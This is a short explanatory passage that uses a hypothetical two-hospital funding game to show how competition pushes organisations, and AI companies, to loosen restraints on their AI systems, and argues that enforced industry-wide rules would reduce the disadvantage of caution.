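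Competition increases what an organization loses by restraining its AI. Suppose two hospitals share $20 million of funding. Each gets $10 million if their waits are equal; otherwise, the one with the shorter wait gets $14 million and the other gets $6 million. If one hospital lets its AI tighten the referral rule and the other doesn't, the restrained hospital loses $4 million even though it serves patients better. Each hospital gains $4 million by tightening the rule, whatever the other does. If both tighten it, each still gets $10 million, but patients at both are worse off.

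AI companies face a similar problem when customers and investors can see what a system achieves more easily than the risks it carries. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, as a ban on tightening the referral rule would for the two hospitals. But someone would have to enforce such a rule, since a hospital that secretly broke the ban would still gain $4 million.
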